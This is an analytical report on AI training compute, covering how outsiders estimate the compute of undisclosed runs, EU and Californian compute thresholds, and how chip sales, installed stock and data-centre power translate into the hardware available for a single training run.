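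The formula is most useful when chips are scarce. For a developer whose cluster won't grow or improve, only algorithmic progress is a reason to wait, and the limit becomes 1 ÷ ln 3 years, or about 332 days. The earlier plan for 1e27 FLOP on 100,000 H100s takes 334 days, which is close to that limit, so the developer should start at once.

With 50,000 H100s, the same plan takes 669 days. By Gottbrath and colleagues' method, the developer would finish soonest by waiting 233 days, by which time better algorithms would have halved the compute it needs, and then training for 332 days. It would finish 104 days earlier than if it started immediately, and could use the chips for experiments while it waited. Waiting half as long would still save 81 days. These savings depend on algorithms improving threefold a year in ways the developer can use, so a cautious planner would wait less or look for more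 chips.

If run lengths do stop growing, the number of chips has to grow faster. The 1e28 FLOP run in the earlier example needed 3.7 million H100-equivalents to finish in 90 days, but would need only about 1.3 million if it could last 8.6 months. A run five times as large, which is a year's growth by Epoch AI's estimate, would need 6.4 million to finish in the same 8.6 months, or 4.6 million if it could last 1.4 times as long.

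For training compute to keep growing fivefold a year, the combined throughput of the chips used for a run must grow 3.6-fold a year while durations grow 1.4-fold, and fivefold once durations stop growing. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Frontier runs would have to use a rising share of all chips to make up the difference. *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, an apparently unpublished Epoch AI draft, notes that this can't continue indefinitely.

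## Estimating the compute of an undisclosed run

Outsiders have three ways to estimate a model's training compute when its developer hasn't published the figure. They can count the operations from the model's design and data, multiply chip-time by throughput, or infer the compute from benchmark scores. Epoch AI prefers them in that order.

### Three methods and how they fail

Counting operations is the first method to try because it doesn't require guessing the hardware's utilisation. If the developer has published the number of active parameters and training tokens, the 6ND rule gives a good estimate of pretraining compute. The method goes wrong when an input is missing, for example when the developer gives only the total parameters or says nothing about reinforcement learning. It can't be used for most closed frontier models, because their developers publish neither the active parameter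 count nor the number of training tokens.

The hardware method applies the budget identity to the reported chips and days. Developers often leave out the number format, which determines the chip's peak rate. If the paper or code reveals the format, Epoch AI uses the peak rate for that format. Otherwise it assumes 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores if the chip has them, ordinary 16-bit arithmetic if it doesn't and the model was published after June 2017, and FP32 in the remaining cases. Estimators usually have to guess utilisation too. Only 22 of 63 frontier models published since 2018 had an estimate of it. Reported chip-hours can also include failed attempts or smaller models, and a cluster's size is only an upper limit on the chips a run used.

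Chip-hours can be estimated from the cost of training. Comments from Anthropic suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $2 per H100-hour, $30 million buys 15 million hours, enough for about 2.1e25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. From the same evidence, Epoch AI estimates between 1.1e25 and 1.0e26 FLOP. The range is wide because the cost, the hourly price and the utilisation are all uncertain.

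The benchmark method starts with models whose compute and scores are both public. For each benchmark, the analyst fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, then reads off the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. The estimate is the median across benchmarks. Epoch AI tested this by hiding the compute of known models one at a time:

| Model | Actual FLOP | Estimated FLOP | Estimate ÷ actual |
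|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0e24 | 4.6e24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0e24 | 3.4e24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9e24 | 1.5e25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8e25 | 2.6e25 | 0.7 |

Over all the tests, the average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0.

The method estimates how much compute a typical model would have needed to score as well, so it overestimates the compute of models with better data or training. Epoch AI limited this problem by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It still didn't apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the others and would have received too high an estimate. It also excluded reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, whose scores depend partly on how much computation they do while answering.

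Compute is also harder to estimate from high scores because the curves flatten near the top. If ten times the compute raises a score from 50% to 88%, one more percentage point implies about 5% more compute at 50% but about 31% more at 95%.

### How the errors combine

Epoch AI estimated the chips and days behind GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, in order to work out its cost. Adding a range for utilisation turns them into an estimate of training compute:

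| Input | Low (10th percentile) | High (90th percentile) | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 40,000 | 100,000 | 2.50 |
| Days | 90 | 165 | 1.83 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 50% | 1.67 |

The first two rows come from Epoch AI. The third is its usual range for large runs, treated as the same kind of interval.

Multiplying the low values, with the H100's BF16 peak, gives 9.2e25 FLOP. Multiplying the high ones gives 7.0e26, which is 7.6 times as much. That range is too wide if the three errors are unrelated, because they would rarely all reach the same extreme together. In a product the logarithms add up, so independent errors combine like this:

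√(ln² 2.50 + ln² 1.83 + ln² 1.67) ≈ 1.21, and e^1.21 ≈ 3.4

The top of the combined range is therefore 3.4 times the bottom. Taking the geometric mean of each row (the square root of low × high) gives a central estimate of 2.6e26 FLOP, with an 80% interval of 1.4e26 to 4.7e26. The 90% interval is 1.2e26 to 5.6e26, a factor of about 2.2 either side of the central estimate. These intervals assume each uncertainty is roughly a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

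The number of chips matters most in this case. Knowing it exactly would reduce the ratio from 3.4 to 2.2, while knowing the utilisation exactly would reduce it only to 3.0.

The formula fails when errors have a common cause, such as a single leak that supplied both the number of chips and the length of the run. It also doesn't account for wrong assumptions about the run. Epoch AI based its chip count on a Microsoft cluster in Goodyear, Arizona. But Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute and that OpenAI had to train across several. If Goodyear held only some of the chips, the estimate of 2.6e26 is too low.

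The blogger tmychow states in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, which would be about 2.1e26 FLOP. Epoch AI's benchmark method gives 6.4e25, a quarter of the hardware figure. The gap is within that method's error, and GPT-4.5 may have scored lower than its compute would suggest. The hardware figure deserves more weight because the tenfold claim roughly agrees with it.

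### Confidence grades

Epoch AI gives each entry in its database one of three grades, which stand for 90% intervals:

| Grade | Actual value lies within | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | a factor of 3 | The developer reported everything, or everything except utilisation |
| Likely | a factor of 10 | Another important detail is ambiguous |
| Speculative | a factor of about 31 | Chips and training time are themselves estimates |

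The three factors correspond to half an order of magnitude, one order, and one and a half orders. Epoch AI's example of a Likely estimate is MedBERT, a medical language model. Its developers trained it for a week on one V100 but didn't report the number format or whether they used the tensor cores. These missing details could change the estimate fourfold.

A grade describes whichever is least certain of training compute, parameter count and dataset size, so a model's compute may be better established than its grade suggests. The top of a Speculative range is nearly a thousand times the bottom.

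### GPT-4 and Grok 4

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's size, data or hardware. Unconfirmed reports after its release in March 2023 described about 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days. With those inputs, Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP implies a utilisation of about 33%. A utilisation of 30–50% would give 1.8e25 to 3.4e25 FLOP.

Those figures depend on the reports being right. Epoch AI's methodology gives GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative estimate, a grade that would allow anything from 6.8e23 to 6.5e26 FLOP. Epoch's 2025 list of models above 1e25 FLOP puts the same figure one step higher, as "low-precision".

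Neither end of the Speculative range is believable, and a range of 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP seems more reasonable. The top would have required about 775,000 A100s over the same period. Their peak throughput equals that of about 245,000 H100s, or some 60% of OpenAI's capacity at the start of 2025, nearly two years after GPT-4 came out. The bottom is close to the compute DeepMind used for Chinchilla, a much weaker model than GPT-4.

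Errors in a well-known estimate can spread to estimates for other models. Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which is 8.4e24 FLOP if GPT-4 used 2.1e25. But Inflection had reported 1.0e25 FLOP for its older and weaker Inflection-2, so Epoch AI entered 1.0e25 for both.

The estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, starts from Grok 3. The data table *Compute-intensive models* lists Grok 3's training compute as 4.64e26 FLOP, based on the training time of a cluster of 100,000 H100s and on xAI's comparisons between its models. At 40% utilisation, that cluster would need 136 days to perform this much computation. Epoch AI then scaled up Grok 3's resources using public statements from xAI, which it describes as often vague, and arrived at 246 million H100-hours for Grok 4. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports one such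 statement, that Grok 4 used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as Grok 3. That ratio can't be converted into FLOP without a figure for Grok 3's reinforcement learning compute.

Epoch AI puts Grok 4's total at about 5e26 FLOP, which is hard to reconcile with its estimate of the chip-hours:

5e26 ÷ (246e6 × 3,600 × 989e12) ≈ 57%

The implied utilization is well above the 35–45% expected for a large dense model on H100s, and far above the 5–20% that Denain and Wu assume for reinforcement learning. At 20–45% utilization, the same chip-hours would supply 1.8e26 to 3.9e26 FLOP. Training in FP8 could explain some of the difference, or the chip-hour figure could be too low. A threefold margin around 5e26 FLOP gives a range of 1.7e26 to 1.5e27, and the chip-hours suggest a total in the lower part of that range.

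### GPT-5 and the models of 2026

Before GPT-5, OpenAI trained each whole-numbered GPT with roughly 100 times as much compute as its predecessor. According to the news site Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed 1e27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the trend. But in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI judges that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although the exact numbers are uncertain.

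Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training had become a better use of compute. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's example, a model that needs $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could achieve the same performance with the new methods by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training.

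OpenAI could have applied these methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because post-training a larger model takes more experiments, compute and carefully designed data. Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023, so OpenAI scaled up post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

This outside account plausibly explains why a smaller run made sense for OpenAI, but it is weaker evidence of how large the run was. The tenfold saving is estimated from limited data and varies by benchmark. The comparison also covers only the final run. OpenAI's projected spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total.

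Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 in September 2026, but there seems to be no public estimate of the compute used to train it or any other closed frontier model of 2026. That month, Epoch AI's summary page still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. A larger run may well have taken place, because parts of the page are out of date. For example, it lists a data centre smaller than Colossus 2 as the largest.

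A forecaster can at least use a developer's total computing capacity to set an upper limit on the size of a run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of the compute each major developer uses, including rented chips. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 could supply about 4.6e27 FLOP in 90 days at 35% utilisation. Any training run on that capacity in the following months would have been smaller, because OpenAI also had to serve users and run experiments.

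### Compute thresholds in law

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count training compute. They aren't binding on providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

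The guidelines give two formulas, the budget identity and the 6ND rule. Providers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and must count every operation equally, whatever the number format. They must estimate the compute before the main pretraining run starts, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold.

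| Counts towards the total | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and other computation that directly updates the parameters | Recomputation to save memory |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing models whose parameters the developer merges or reuses | Training a larger "teacher" model for distillation |
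| | Training reward models, which score attempts in reinforcement learning |
| | Evaluations, exploratory research and failed data experiments |

Epoch AI's estimates exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data, so they don't always match the legal count. If Epoch lists a model at 9e24 FLOP and generating private synthetic training data took another 25% as much compute, the legal total is about 1.1e25 FLOP.

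The 6ND rule is safe when a model's width is much larger than a twelfth of the context length. A footnote on the rule appears to mistakenly use the number of parameters instead of the width, and nearly every language model passes that test. Width matters because attention increases the 6ND count by a fraction of about context length ÷ (12 × width) when the software skips masked positions. With a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens, attention more than doubles the operations per token, even though the model easily passes the footnote's test.

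A provider with its own records can realistically meet the 30% margin, but outsiders rarely can. In 2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models that it estimated at 1e25 FLOP or more, and another 22 that it believed were below that threshold but couldn't rule out. A regulator who suspects that a provider has miscounted the compute of a model near the threshold would therefore need the provider's records.

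Compute also helps determine which models count as general-purpose under the guidelines. The indicative test is whether a model was trained with more than 1e23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

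American rules have used a threshold ten times the EU's for the most capable models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 1e26 operations, counting the original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, used the same number, as did California's earlier bill SB-1047. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* found no model above 1e26 FLOP when SB-1047 was still a proposal.

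A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

### What the thresholds miss

Policy writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI argue in a joint article that training compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. Google has an interest in this question because rules based on training compute apply to its models, but the article's examples don't depend on that interest.

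The first example is reasoning training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. The article's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o with less than 10% extra training compute, though o1 also uses more compute per answer. Both EU and Californian rules count reinforcement learning compute, so the objection is that they give it too little weight. A model trained with 9.0e24 FLOP would reach 9.9e24 after 10% more compute for reasoning, which is still below the EU threshold, even if the extra training made it far more capable.

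Computation after a model's release doesn't count toward its training compute. A developer can improve a finished model by letting it reason for longer or by giving it tools, as Anthropic did with its coding product Claude Code.

Distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, exposes a different gap. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, produces its predictions for 10 trillion tokens of text, and a student with 40 billion parameters learns from them:

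| What the student's total includes | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 2.4e24 |
| The same, plus running the teacher | 1.0e25 |
| The same, plus training the teacher | 5.8e25 |

The EU guidelines exclude the teacher's training. They include the generation of private synthetic data, but don't make clear whether a teacher's predicted probabilities count as data. The student's legal status could depend on the answer, since the middle total is 1.04e25.

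The main defense of a compute threshold is that it only has to identify models that deserve a closer look. Developers allocate compute before training, when there is no finished model to test, and auditors can check it afterwards and compare it between companies. According to the joint article, the most advanced capabilities will probably keep appearing among the models with the most compute. The article recommends combining compute with capability tests, or regulating particular uses or whole companies.

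EU law already allows for some of the errors. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy". It can designate a model below 1e25 FLOP as a systemic risk, and the provider of a model above that threshold can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced. Under the guidelines, later development by the same provider counts as part of the original model's lifecycle, so the obligations that apply to the original model may extend to some distilled versions. A version distilled by a different company would need a separate designation if its training compute were below the threshold.

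## Measuring the hardware available for training

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but OpenAI's largest training run at that time probably used a few hundred thousand at most. Some of the chips had not yet been installed, other companies used most of the rest, and OpenAI needed many of its own for experiments and for serving users. A forecaster needs separate estimates of the chips sold, installed, available to a given company, and used in a single training run, because confusing one of these quantities with another can easily cause a tenfold error.

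### Inferring sales from company accounts

Chip makers rarely say how many chips they sell. NVIDIA's chips account for over 60% of the computing power that Epoch AI tracks, so the estimate for NVIDIA matters most. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how to work backwards from the company's revenue:

1. Take NVIDIA's quarterly revenue from data-centre computing, which excludes networking equipment, and subtract a few percent for software and cloud services.
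2. Divide the rest among chip models, mainly using what executives tell investors.
3. Divide each model's revenue by its estimated average price.

In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, NVIDIA earned $11 billion from Blackwell chips. Epoch AI puts the price of a GB200 at $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU, or about $37,000 in the middle:

$11 billion ÷ $37,000 ≈ 297,000 GPUs ≈ 750,000 H100-equivalents

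About 70% of that quarter fell in 2024, which gives roughly 210,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's database lists 201,000 for the last calendar quarter of 2024.

The price is the least reliable input. Analysts put the price of a GB200 rack at $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU, but that also covers networking equipment and other parts, so some of the money goes to other companies or to a different line in NVIDIA's accounts.

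Totals from NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a check on Epoch AI's model of GPU shipments. Huang said that through October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) and 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell GPU separately, so the second figure represents 3 million whole GPUs, and multiplying 6 million by the rating of a whole GPU would double the result. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper GPUs and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs. The Hopper figure is above Huang's and the Blackwell figure is 15% below his, so the errors partly cancel. The model's total in H100-equivalents is about 7% below the one implied by Huang's numbers.

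Epoch AI uses different methods for other chipmakers. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Broadcom's revenue from TPUs and divides it by the cost of making each one plus Broadcom's margin. For Amazon, it relies mainly on a company statement about Trainium2 volumes, and for Huawei, on outside analysts. Epoch AI says most of the resulting 90% intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. It is most confident in its estimates for NVIDIA and least confident in those for Amazon.

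### How fast new capacity is growing

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. An earlier estimate from Epoch AI was 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Both describe quarterly sales, and most of the difference comes from the starting date. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT, growth was roughly sixfold. One such year followed by two years at the newer rate gives an average of:

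(6 × 2.5 × 2.5)^(1/3) ≈ 3.3

This check is rough because Epoch AI fitted a trend line instead of averaging years, but it shows that the older figure can be right for its period and still overstate current growth.

Growth in the total number of chips follows growth in sales with a delay. Epoch AI estimates that the global stock tripled in 2025, although that year's additions were only 2.7 times those of 2024. The stock was small compared with a year's sales, so it could triple even though sales grew by less than that.

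Sales growth may be slowing further. Epoch AI sees some sign of this since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. NVIDIA hadn't yet recorded any revenue from its Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026. A later figure in Epoch AI's *AI chips* is limited evidence against a slowdown, since it covers only one supplier in one quarter. Measured in H100-equivalents, Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, to roughly 800,000, and the rest of the increase came from more powerful chips.

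New capacity grows because companies spend more each year and each dollar buys more computing power. The largest cloud companies have raised their capital spending by about 70% a year, and chip price-performance has improved by 49% a year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives about 2.5, which matches the observed annual growth factor for new capacity.

### Why price-performance came in jumps

Epoch AI measures price-performance by adding up the peak throughput of all the chips sold in a quarter, adjusted for number format, and dividing by the money spent on them. Price-performance grew by 49% a year between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Chips that sell in large numbers count for more, so the average hardly moves when a better chip is announced but rises quickly once buyers switch to it.

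The next table shows this calculation for three quarters, using Epoch AI's sales and price data. In the last column, 1 is the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price.

| Quarter | Hopper's share of spending | Blackwell's share of spending | Average performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | 48% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 70% | 0% | 0.98 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1% | 79% | 2.3 |

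For the first 15 months, average performance per dollar rose only slightly. The H100 dominated sales, and its price fell slowly, from about $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024. Then spending moved to the GB200 and GB300, which offer 1.8 and 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, and the average more than doubled in 18 months.

The trend line's 49% a year is a poor guide to any single year. Purchases in 2024 were 23% better value than in 2023, and purchases in 2025 were 91% better value than in 2024. The end points alone give a lower rate, about 40% a year, because the trend line also depends on when the jump came.

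The average also mixes two kinds of price. It uses what customers pay for NVIDIA's chips, including NVIDIA's large profit margin, but what Google and Amazon pay their suppliers for their own chips. This makes a TPU v6e look nearly six times as cost-effective as an H100, though a customer renting TPUs from Google wouldn't get that value. If Google's share of spending rises, measured price-performance will improve even if outside buyers gain nothing.

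A longer series gives a similar rate. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) covers chips from the mid-2000s to 2025 and finds that dense FP16 throughput doubled every 1.43 years, while release prices doubled about every five years. Together these imply that throughput per dollar grew about 41% a year. Memory size and bandwidth doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, so they improved much more slowly per dollar than throughput did.

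### Chips waiting for installation

A chip that NVIDIA has sold may not be installed yet. NVIDIA can record a sale before the chip reaches the data centre, for example when it sells to a company that assembles servers. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks.

Epoch AI allows for the delay between a chip's sale and its first use by counting only chips sold before an earlier date. If the delay is one quarter, the stock operating at the end of 2025 was what makers had sold by the end of September, or about 16 million H100-equivalents. If it is two quarters, the stock was about 12 million. These estimates are 20% and 40% below the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. The difference is large because sales were growing so fast. If the stock grew by only 20% a year, a one-quarter delay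 would lower the estimate by less than 5%.

Retired chips make much less difference to the total. Epoch AI doesn't subtract them, but its database includes only about 1.6 million H100-equivalents from 2022 and 2023. Even if owners had scrapped all of those chips by the end of 2025, the total would be only 8% lower.

### Converting a site's power into chips

Satellite images, permits and company statements often show how much power a data centre can use but seldom how many chips it holds, so analysts estimate the number of chips from the power. According to Epoch AI, a site needs roughly twice the combined maximum power of its chips, because other server parts, networking and cooling also use electricity.

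Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity in 2026. If all its chips are Trainium2s, each rated at 500 watts and equivalent to 0.66 H100s, the calculation is:

1.1e9 W ÷ (2 × 500 W) = 1.1 million chips

1.1 million × 0.66 ≈ 720,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch AI gives about 700,000. The answer depends heavily on the type of chip. By the same rule, 1.1 gigawatts would support:

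| Chip | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | 1,100,000 | 720,000 |
| H100 | 790,000 | 790,000 |
| GB300 | 390,000 | 990,000 |
| GB200 | 460,000 | 1,160,000 |

The GB300 does worse than the GB200 here because it uses more power for the same 8-bit rate. Its additional FP4 throughput doesn't count.

A few owners disclose their chips, which makes the estimate more reliable. SpaceXAI has done so for Colossus 2 in Memphis, but published figures for the site still differ widely, mostly because it was growing and the figures are for different dates. In June 2026, Epoch AI listed 560,000 H100-equivalents in operation as of April and expected 1.1 million from the start of July. In November, it put the site at 1.5 million.

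The increase from 1.1 to 1.5 million has no published explanation, but it fits SpaceXAI's plans. In May, Epoch AI reported that the company was aiming to expand the site to around 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or roughly 550,000 Blackwell GPUs, so the 1.1 million expected for July was probably one stage of that expansion.

| Site | Main users | H100-equivalents | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Anthropic | 1.5 million | November 2026 |
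| Meta Prometheus | Meta | 1.0 million | October 2026, projected |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 1.0 million | November 2026, projected |
| Goodnight | Google DeepMind | 2.0 million | October 2027, projected |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | not known | 3.5 million | November 2027, projected |
| Meta Hyperion | Meta | 3.7 million | January 2028, projected |

All the projections except Hyperion's come from the June data, and Hyperion's was the same in November. Epoch AI expects its estimates for the largest sites to be within a factor of 1.3, and its dates within three months, 80% of the time, but the projections are less certain. For example, the June data showed no working chips at Hyperion even for December 2026, so Meta would have to bring all 3.7 million H100-equivalents into use in about a year.

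The record for computing performance at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The older growth rate for chip sales is the same by coincidence. The trend rests on only ten observations, several of them from the same sites, and when Epoch AI varied the data within their likely errors, the rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found slower growth of about 2.5-fold a year over a longer period, with the number of chips and the speed of each chip both growing 1.6-fold a year. The electrical power these systems needed doubled every year.

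### Chips a developer controls

The owner of a chip is often not its user. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what each leading developer used for research, training and running its models in December 2025:

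| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The estimate for OpenAI is based on a disclosure that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, and it works out to about 1,100 watts per H100-equivalent. Under the rule used for New Carlisle, an H100 needs 1,400 watts and a GB200 needs about 950 watts per H100-equivalent, so the estimate is consistent with a fleet of mostly Blackwell chips and many older ones.

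Dividing OpenAI's 1.74 million by the operating stock gives 11% if chips take one quarter to install and 15% if they take two. Epoch AI's range of 10–15% comes from this calculation. Dividing by all chips sold would give less than 9%. The five developers together used 38% to 51% of the operating stock. The rest went to smaller developers, to others running openly available models, and to systems such as those that choose posts and advertisements on social networks.

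The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are less certain because Google and Meta also use chips for many other purposes. Google owned about a quarter of all AI compute, but it says about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the other half with products such as recommendation systems. Counting all of Google's chips as DeepMind's would make DeepMind appear to have three times as much compute as OpenAI, when the two probably had similar amounts.

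OpenAI's total also leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models. Epoch AI thinks including them would add around 25%. These chips matter for estimating how many people a model can serve, but OpenAI can't train on them.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times the reported $16 billion for 2025. Anthropic spent just over 40% as much as OpenAI in both 2024 and 2025, or roughly $7 billion in 2025. Its spending reportedly doubled in a single quarter of 2026, from about $3 billion to $6 billion.

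A developer that triples its spending may not get three times as many chips. Better price-performance lets a dollar buy more, but the 30% rise in rental prices in 2026 has the opposite effect on new contracts. The year's spending also depends on when new capacity arrives. Suppose a developer starts the year with one million H100-equivalents and ends it with four million. If capacity grows steadily, the developer pays for an average of 2.5 million over the year, but if most of the chips arrive in December, it pays for little more than one million.

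### Chips given to one run

Developers divide their chips between research and serving users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, after giving research and development a larger share in 2024. Most of the research share goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that the company never releases.

Denain and Wu measured the share of research compute spending that goes to final runs, the pretraining and post-training that produce released models. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the operations used to train each released model, converted them to chip-hours and priced these at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They compared the total with spending one quarter earlier, because a developer pays for training before the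 model comes out. OpenAI's figures come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

| Developer and period | Spending on research compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The share MiniMax spent on final training runs depends on a guess about how much compute it used to train its video models. Without those models the share would be about 12%, but that is too low because the spending total still includes the research behind them. Three companies are too few to test whether developers that follow others need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this idea, but Z.ai doesn't.

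These figures are shares of spending, and a forecaster needs to make two conversions before using them. One adjusts for utilisation, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs. If final runs take 10% of the spending at 30% utilisation and everything else runs at 15%, final runs account for 18% of the operations.

Shares of a year's spending also differ from shares of the chips. A developer that gives 40% of its research chips to one run for 90 days uses only 10% of the year's chip-hours. Applying this to OpenAI gives a rough path from world sales to a single run:

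| Quantity at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sold worldwide | 20 million | Company accounts |
| Operating worldwide | 12–16 million | Installation delay of one or two quarters |
| Used by OpenAI | 1.7 million | Disclosed power |
| Used by OpenAI for research and training | 850,000 | Even split |
| Used for final runs, averaged over a year | 85,000 | 10% of research compute, close to the 2024 share |
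| Used for one 90-day run, if it was the year's only one | 340,000 | The same chip-hours in 90 days |

The last row is uncertain. OpenAI trains more than one model a year, which would make each run smaller, and its 2024 share may not have lasted. A run could also be larger than the row shows, because the company could take chips from experiments if it thought a large run was worth the delay. Few sites could have held such a run at the time. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta had about 370,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, but OpenAI shared it with Microsoft.

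### What limits the supply of chips

An AI chip needs three scarce components: a logic die, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and advanced packaging. The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and HBM consists of stacked memory chips. The manufacturer TSMC uses a packaging process called CoWoS to set the die and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* finds that demand has strained the supply of all three since 2023.

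Shortages of packaging and memory are harder to relieve than shortages of logic dies. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Outbidding every other customer would have gotten them at most about 11% more packaging and memory, so further growth required new production lines. They could have gotten more logic dies by paying more for capacity used by makers of phones and computers.

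Packaging was the first major bottleneck, in late 2024 and early 2025. Since then, the bottleneck seems to have shifted towards memory. Epoch AI reports that between the start of 2024 and the end of 2025, memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. Memory's rising share doesn't prove there is a shortage, because newer chips also carry more memory. The B300 has about 100 gigabytes more than the B200, which adds around $1,500 to its production cost at $15 per gigabyte.

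Power limits where chips can run, and owners must arrange it long before the chips arrive. Building a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years. If power were the main constraint, sold chips should pile up uninstalled. CoreWeave's installation time fell during 2025, which suggests this was not happening, at least at that company.

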